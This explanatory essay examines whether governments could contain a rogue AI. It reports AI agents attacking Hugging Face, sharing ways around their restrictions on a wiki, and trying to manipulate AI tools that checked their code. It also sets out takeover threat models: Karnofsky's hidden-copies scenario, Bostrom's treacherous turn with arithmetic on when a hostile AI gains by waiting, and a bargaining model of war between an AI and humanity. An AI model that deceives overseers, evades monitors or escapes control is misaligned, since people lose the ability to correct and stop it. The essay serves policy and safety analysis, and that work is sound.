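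The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and models that a company has not offered to customers. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

One of the bill's triggers is unintended AI behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. This threshold is fairly low compared with the one in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which reserves "catastrophe" for events that kill at least dozens of people or do billions of dollars of damage. The 26 deaths in RAND's scenario would meet the bill's threshold, but in the first turn nobody knew that an AI had caused them, or whose it was. Officials would need to know both before they could order the right company to switch off its model.

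The United Kingdom has wider emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the loss of energy, money or communications. The regulations can ban activities and let officials take or destroy property, which could plausibly cover closing a data centre. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers must also be satisfied that existing laws are not enough. They did not use these powers even for Covid-19, so nobody knows how quickly they would use them against an AI.

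British ministers can require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend a network provider to protect public safety or national security. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would also let ministers give instructions to companies, including large data centres, when a cyber threat endangers national security.

In the European Union, responsibility is split between the European Commission and national governments. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine those that refuse. This procedure is meant for taking unsafe products off the market and wasn't designed to be used within minutes. Under the EU's cybersecurity rules, national authorities can give binding instructions to important companies, including cloud providers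 and data centres. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so stopping an AI running in Ireland, Germany and Finland might require three governments to act.

All of these powers apply to companies that can obey. None of them would reach copies of an AI on hijacked home computers abroad.

### Limits on soldiers

Democracies restrict the use of soldiers at home for good historical reasons, but this slows down their strongest security forces. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The Insurrection Act is the main exception. Riots began in Los Angeles on 29 April 1992, and President George H. W. Bush invoked the act two days later, after California's governor had asked for help. Military commanders can act without approval to save lives if local officials ask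 and there is no time to get it. State governors can also call out their own National Guard, and some have used Guard cyber specialists against ransomware.

British soldiers normally help civil authorities only when those authorities ask and a defence minister agrees. A bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena on the night of 22 May 2017. The prime minister announced a deployment the following evening, and soldiers began guarding important sites on 24 May. This freed armed police for other work, but it was far too slow to affect an attack under way.

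Germany's limits are stricter. In 2006 its constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board.

France already had armed soldiers on the streets of Paris when gunmen killed 90 people at the Bataclan concert hall in November 2015, but the soldiers needed an order to intervene. A police officer told a parliamentary inquiry that his headquarters had refused to let him use the soldiers standing outside.

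These limits matter less in a cyberattack than in an attack by many drones or robots at once, when the police might need soldiers' help.

### The argument over emergency powers

Supporters of standing powers want to settle the legal questions before an attack, so that officials don't spend the first hours looking for a law that applies. A company may hesitate to switch off a profitable service that hospitals use, and a lawful order would give it some protection if customers sued. Purpose-built powers could also be less disruptive. The Kill Switch Act would let officials start by restricting one ability, whereas the export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its models from everyone.

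Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against cyber intrusions (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expected officials to misuse it, and companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first point is strong for an AI that has already escaped from its developer, but weaker for a model still running on the company's own servers, as OpenAI's was.

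The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about powers that state governors already have. Many state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any "man-made" threat to life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato fears that public alarm about AI will make such declarations normal before there is any real emergency.

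One proposal would require objective evidence, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved, before a government could declare an emergency. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also expire on a fixed date, and renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would specify which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

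Experience during Covid-19 supports Cato's case for deciding this early. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that the governor had used to extend emergency declarations, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and the argument had become partisan.

Cato says its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours. This is clearly true of the 14-day vote and the expiry date, which apply only afterwards. The demand for independent evidence could cause delay, depending on what the experts have to establish. They could confirm within minutes that half a state had lost power, but might need a week to prove that an AI was responsible. A law could avoid this by letting officials take small, reversible steps on evidence of the damage alone, and requiring evidence of the cause before harsher ones.

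In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator's objection can prevent. The Senate blocked the bill (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation in the new Congress, but expects divided government to make its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

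### Preparations so far

Governments have done little planning for an AI that escapes control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no agreement on the warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection depends heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The study recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, consider compulsory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers, and that developers write and practise escalation procedures. OpenAI's handling of its early alerts a year later fits these findings well.

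Politics has slowed the American government's preparations. Michael Garcia, who was CISA's associate chief of policy until June 2026, told the journalists Sanger and Volz that officials feared "getting ahead of the president". He said that technology executives had called the president to complain about possible policies, and that officials then changed or dropped them. The administration had set up a voluntary 30-day safety review of new models before their release, but the review excluded models that anyone can download. Such a review may prevent some attacks, but it doesn't provide a procedure for responding to one.

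AI companies have held their own exercises. In October 2026 Axios reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it ran exercises on a range of scenarios and did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

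According to Axios, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives hope to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. This political preparation would not make containment any faster, but the companies may also have technical plans they haven't described. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent, but gives no details.

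The United States and China have begun to set up the line that RAND's players wanted. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as being set up, and said it was meant to let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

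Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but did not describe them. Without an official text, this is weak evidence that the channel already works.

Its value will depend on practical matters such as what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line, questions an investor raised in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. A guilty government would also say that its agents had escaped. An innocent government might have to share its agents' records to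 be believed, and those records could reveal how its best models work.

The two sides also have to answer each other's calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls about minor incidents would be an easy way to start, and would let both governments measure how many minutes it takes to reach someone who can make a decision.

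## How the argument changes as AI becomes more capable

A crisis line and a clear shutdown law help only if officials can reach the AI and people can manage without it. Both conditions may become harder to meet as AI improves. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems into four kinds by their capability and entrenchment, meaning how widely a system has spread through infrastructure and how much people and institutions depend on it.

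The table applies the four premises of the argument for quick containment to each kind. The verdicts are rough judgements, not Gruetzemacher's.

| Kind of system | 1. People notice soon | 2. Responders can reach it | 3. Responders are stronger, and it can't replace its losses | 4. Little harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance system (less capable, not entrenched) | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually |
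| Replicating swarm (less capable, entrenched) | Yes | Only in part | Stronger, but it replaces its losses | Depends how fast it grows |
| Newly escaped system (capable, not entrenched) | Doubtful | Yes, once they find it | Yes, for now | Only if they find it in time |
| Entrenched rogue AI (capable, entrenched) | Perhaps too late | Only by harming people as well | Doubtful | No |

A nuisance system may resist shutdown and could do significant harm, but it lacks the skill or access to be hard to contain, so sceptics are right about such systems almost by definition. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, handled a similar case in July 2026. AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its hacking tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines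 within about an hour of a security alert, and it has found no real-world harm. However, the tests ran over four days, and the hour counts only the time after the alert, so full containment may have taken much longer.

A replicating swarm consists of many fairly simple agents spread across cloud services, home computers and other devices. People would probably notice it because of its size, but responders can clean only the machines they can reach, and the swarm keeps copying itself to new ones.

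A newly escaped system is far more capable, but for a short time people could still identify and unplug the computers it runs on. Containing it depends almost entirely on whether they notice before it has set itself up elsewhere. Hugging Face probably took more than 40 hours to recognise the attack by OpenAI's agents, which would be too slow if an escaped AI needed only a day to set itself up on other computers.

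All four kinds act outside human control, but Gruetzemacher calls only the last one "rogue AI". A rogue AI anticipates attempts to contain it, prepares against them, and may own money or physical assets.

An entrenched AI can be hard to reach because it has spread widely, and harmful to switch off because people depend on it. The second problem can occur without the first. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system might run in a single room that any technician could enter, but patients could die if the technician unplugged it.

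An AI could also become entrenched without attacking anyone, because companies and governments may install it themselves. Containment time would not include the years when people were giving the AI more to control. By the time the attack began, the AI could already be in the last row of the table.

### Could AI systems outnumber everyone else?

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity if enough of them worked together. He co-founded the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic.

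His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He supposed that developers would build the first AI with human-level skills around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers that trained the model could then run it for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds}$$

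or about 300 million years. In other words, they could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies with the same hardware.

Karnofsky's inputs are very uncertain, but his conclusion would hold even if they were very wrong. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would still be 3 million copies, more than the number of people in the US armed forces.

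Karnofsky accepted that people could switch off the servers once the AI systems started causing trouble, so the systems would need property where they were safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, perhaps without knowing what it was for. Or the AI systems might trick a company into thinking they were doing its work while they used its servers for their own plans. From there they could recruit more people, develop weapons and break into other computers. Most of them would behave normally until they were ready. Karnofsky compared them to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated revolts that are bound to fail.

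Karnofsky's argument is strong on why defenders' advantage in numbers may not last, but weaker on how the AI systems would get from a developer's data centre to somewhere safe. All 300 million copies would start on someone else's computers, where one company could stop them all at once, and they would still need people to maintain the hardware. Karnofsky also assumed that the systems wanted to defeat humanity and would cooperate to do it, because he was asking only whether they could win.

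### Why a capable system might wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* why good behaviour by an AI might not be reassuring. A system with hostile goals would cooperate while it was weak, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off. It would attack only when it expected to win. Bostrom called this switch the treacherous turn.

If he is right, the attacks that people see and defeat come mostly from weaker or less patient systems. Suppose 100 AI systems have hostile goals. Eighty are weak or reckless, so they attack immediately and lose. The other 20 are capable enough to wait. Security forces have contained all 80 attacks, but that record would be the same whether they could defeat all of the remaining 20 systems or none of them.

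Waiting has a cost, however. Companies replace their leading models every few months, and a system that waits may no longer be running when its chance comes, or training may have changed its goals. If s is the chance that it lasts until then with the same goals, waiting is the better choice only if

$$s \times p_{\text{later}} > p_{\text{now}}$$

where the two values of p are its chances of success. Say an AI has a 2 per cent chance of winning now and would have a 60 per cent chance in three years. If it has a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 6 per cent chance overall, so it waits. If its chance of lasting is only 1 per cent, waiting gives it 0.6 per cent, so it attacks now and will almost certainly lose.

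Gruetzemacher makes the same point without the arithmetic. He thinks a system that knows it will soon be replaced, perhaps by a better-aligned model, may take significant risks. This supports the sceptics' argument, because some fairly capable systems would then attack too early, and people could learn from defeating them.

But a system could improve its chance of surviving by hiding a copy of itself. It might also expect its successor to share its goals, in which case being replaced would do little to set them back. Better defences can also give an AI more reason to wait, if they reduce its chance of winning now more than its chance of winning later.

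### When defenders rely on AI

Defenders will need AI to keep up with an attacker that works at machine speed, just as Hugging Face needed it to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. But relying more on AI also makes its failures more damaging to defenders.

Defensive AI can be unreliable. Suppose three programs check the same network, and each misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one attack in 1,000. If they all run on the same AI model, they may miss mostly the same attacks, and together miss nearly one in ten, about as many as a single program would. A government that buys all its defensive tools from one developer could have this problem without realising it.

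Defensive AI might also coordinate with the attackers, a possibility that worried Karnofsky. It might even run on the same model as the attacker, since only a few companies make the most capable models. Officials who suspected coordination would have to either trust the tools or work without them at human speed. There is no evidence that any defensive AI has deliberately sided with an attacker. But iTnews reported that during AISI's July tests, an agent tried to manipulate AI tools that might check its code. This suggests that an attacker could turn defensive AI against its owner even if that AI was not hostile to begin with.

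Defenders can prepare for both problems by using models from several developers and practising without AI. They can also keep an older model for emergencies. It would be less capable, but people would have had longer to find its faults, and it might be too weak to plan a betrayal.

Supporters of the containment argument reply that AI helps defenders too. Developers can give security teams a new model before other customers get it, and defenders can use it on their own networks with full access to their records. This advantage holds while the most capable models behave as intended and stay under their developers' control. It shrinks if an equally capable model escapes or criminals can download one.

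Supporters also reply that rival AI systems may not cooperate with each other. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because nobody wants to go first. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate.

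So far, agents from the same developer have cooperated readily. OpenAI's agents turned a little-used German programmers' wiki into a meeting place, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). They left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Nobody had told them to. But they all came from one company, so this is weak evidence about how a Chinese model and an American one would treat each other. Karnofsky thought similar training might give AI systems goals closer to one another's than to ours. Even if it doesn't, a war between rival AI systems could do people great harm.

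### When war becomes likely

An AI with some chance of winning might still prefer a deal, because war destroys things both sides want. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses a standard model from the study of war to examine when a deal would fail.

An AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything that is left, but the war destroys a share d. If the AI wins with probability p, it expects p(1 − d) from fighting and humanity expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides therefore prefer peace if the AI's share x satisfies

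$$p(1-d) < x < 1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is always as wide as the share of resources the war would destroy, so there is room for a deal whenever a war would destroy anything. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both than fighting.

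The AI and officials can end up fighting when they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so it demands a share of at least 40 per cent (0.5 × 0.8). Officials put its chance at 5 per cent, so they will offer it at most 24 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). No division satisfies both, so they fight.

Confidence in quick containment can therefore make a war more likely. Officials who are certain of winning will offer at most 20 per cent, so an AI that puts its chances of winning above 25 per cent would rather fight. The officials will probably win quickly if they are right, but otherwise they will have started a war they could have avoided.

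Goldstein thinks people are likely to be overconfident in this way, because many assume AI will never be more than a docile tool. Both sides would also find it hard to estimate the odds, because a test score can't be converted into a chance of winning a war, nobody has fought a war like this before, and each side may bluff about its strength.

A deal can fail even when both sides agree about the odds, if one of them is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose a war would again destroy 20 per cent of the resources, and the AI's chance of winning is 10 per cent this year but will be 80 per cent next year. If humanity attacks now, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the resources each year, or 1.44 over two years. If humanity waits, the AI could expect 0.64 by fighting next year, so it will leave humanity no more than 0.36. Even if the AI gave up everything this year, humanity would get only 1.36 over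 the two years, so it does better by attacking now.

The AI could promise to take less next year, but nobody could make it keep the promise. It might also realize that people have a reason to attack it, and strike first despite poor odds. Or it might hide how fast it is improving, which fits Bostrom's prediction and would make people's estimates even less accurate. Goldstein compares the situation to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a nuclear power. He notes that a deal about an off-switch has the same weakness, since an AI that accepts an off-switch immediately becomes less powerful.

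Once a war begins, both sides might still want to limit it. Human enemies sometimes do this by respecting obvious lines, such as a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side knows that the other has borders and civilians to protect too. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may be in human cities. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Without familiar lines to rely on, it may not be that confident.

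The model applies only to AI with roughly human-level power, because a system that is merely a nuisance has little to bargain with and an overwhelmingly powerful one would have no need to bargain. It also assumes that the AI reasons strategically about conflicting goals, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test. Goldstein identifies conditions that would make a war more likely, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

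### What tests of current models show

AISI measures hacking ability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10. AISI pointed out that abilities can therefore jump without a new model release.

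The Last Ones had no defenders. Nobody was looking for the intruder, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with better protection and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. This is the clearest evidence that success against one generation of AI may be a poor guide to success against the next.

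Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

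The tests therefore show that AI can break in, but not that it can stay in once people respond. A good security team would have had most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, but Hugging Face would probably have been too late at the speed it managed in July.

To resist containment for long, an AI also has to replace what it loses. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks that test parts of this ability, such as renting computers and copying a model's files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but on only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a model that passed every task would have shown only that it could copy itself when nobody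 was trying to remove the copies.

METR and AISI also measure AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. The time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Two newer models then exceeded the faster trend. METR estimates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

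AISI and METR are running out of tasks that are hard enough. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and the best models now nearly always succeed at its longest tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. AISI can still calculate a time horizon only because it limits how much text each model may process on a task. The newest models may therefore be much more capable than the measurements suggest, but we can't tell by how much.

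A long time horizon doesn't necessarily make an AI hard to contain. AISI's estimates are for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. If a hidden AI had to complete ten such tasks in a row, and any failure would expose it, its chance of staying hidden would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Tests also let a model fail without consequences, whereas a real attacker's mistakes can alert the people it is trying to avoid.

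The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of some of the abilities an AI would need to escape control. It concluded that AI systems at the time did not have these abilities at a dangerous level, and called the risk "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. But the report came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face and the Zero Energy results.

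### The dispute over agent swarms

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Franzen quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). Amodei was imagining a more capable version of the swarm that had attacked Hugging Face, and thought it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

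Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security experts disagreed about this. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said thousands of agents could be disruptive even if their decisions were only "good enough".

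Numa Dhamani of iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Amodei gave few details. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the objection most relevant to containment: AI agents need a model and a lot of computing, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run. A company that provides the model can watch the agents and cut them off. Attackers who download a model instead still have to pay for the computing.

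The Zero Energy figures give a rough idea of how much the cost of computing would limit an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, so running a million such agents for one day would cost around $260 million. Few criminals could pay that. But an AI that had hijacked a large data centre wouldn't have to pay, and agents could leave a simple program that needs little computing power on each computer they captured and move on. The cost of computing therefore limits people who rent computers much more than it limits an AI that steals them.

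Amodei's critics have the better case against a takeover of the entire internet, an idea that even his supporters in Sabin's article did not defend. Madduluri's version is more plausible. NotPetya did around $10 billion of damage in 2017 without any AI, so a swarm could do far less than Amodei fears and still cause enormous harm. Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months runs until September 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

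### What a defeated attack teaches

The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI called a warning shot, prompted some preparation besides the shutdown bill in Congress. Anthropic promised to give outside safety evaluators permanent access similar to its employees', and OpenAI said it would do the same. Outsiders with that access might have understood the early alerts that OpenAI's leaders misread. After its agents misbehaved, AISI began adding real-time monitoring and searched about 40,000 records of past tests.

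People can also draw the wrong conclusion from incidents that are minor or becoming rarer. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei wrote that the July incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He thought people could also easily dismiss it as one company's failure, although similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. In 2014, Bostrom imagined a scenario in which accidents with simple AI systems, such as self-driving vehicle crashes, become rarer over the years as the systems get smarter. People in his scenario conclude that smarter AI is safer, and stop worrying just before a system becomes smart enough to deceive them.

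A warning is also useless if nobody hears it. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used software library, in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The public didn't learn about the RubyGems incident until September. People also often ignore the warnings they do hear. Haigh admitted that the security advice he gave after the Zero Energy tests wasn't new.

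Even a long run of successes would be limited evidence that security forces could contain later attacks. If they contained 20 attacks out of 20, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate they would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing all 20. That upper limit applies only to future attackers similar to the first 20, not to more capable attackers or those that waited to attack.

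The reason an attack failed is a better guide to future attacks than the failure itself. OpenAI should also be able to shut down a more capable system, as long as it stays on OpenAI's computers. But a more careful system wouldn't reveal itself by overloading a software store, and one trying to do damage wouldn't stop at a good test score.

Investigators could test some of these lessons by rebuilding a failed attack in a sealed environment, replacing the attacker with a newer model, and checking whether the same defences still work. They would also need to include human responders, whom AISI has so far left out of its ranges.
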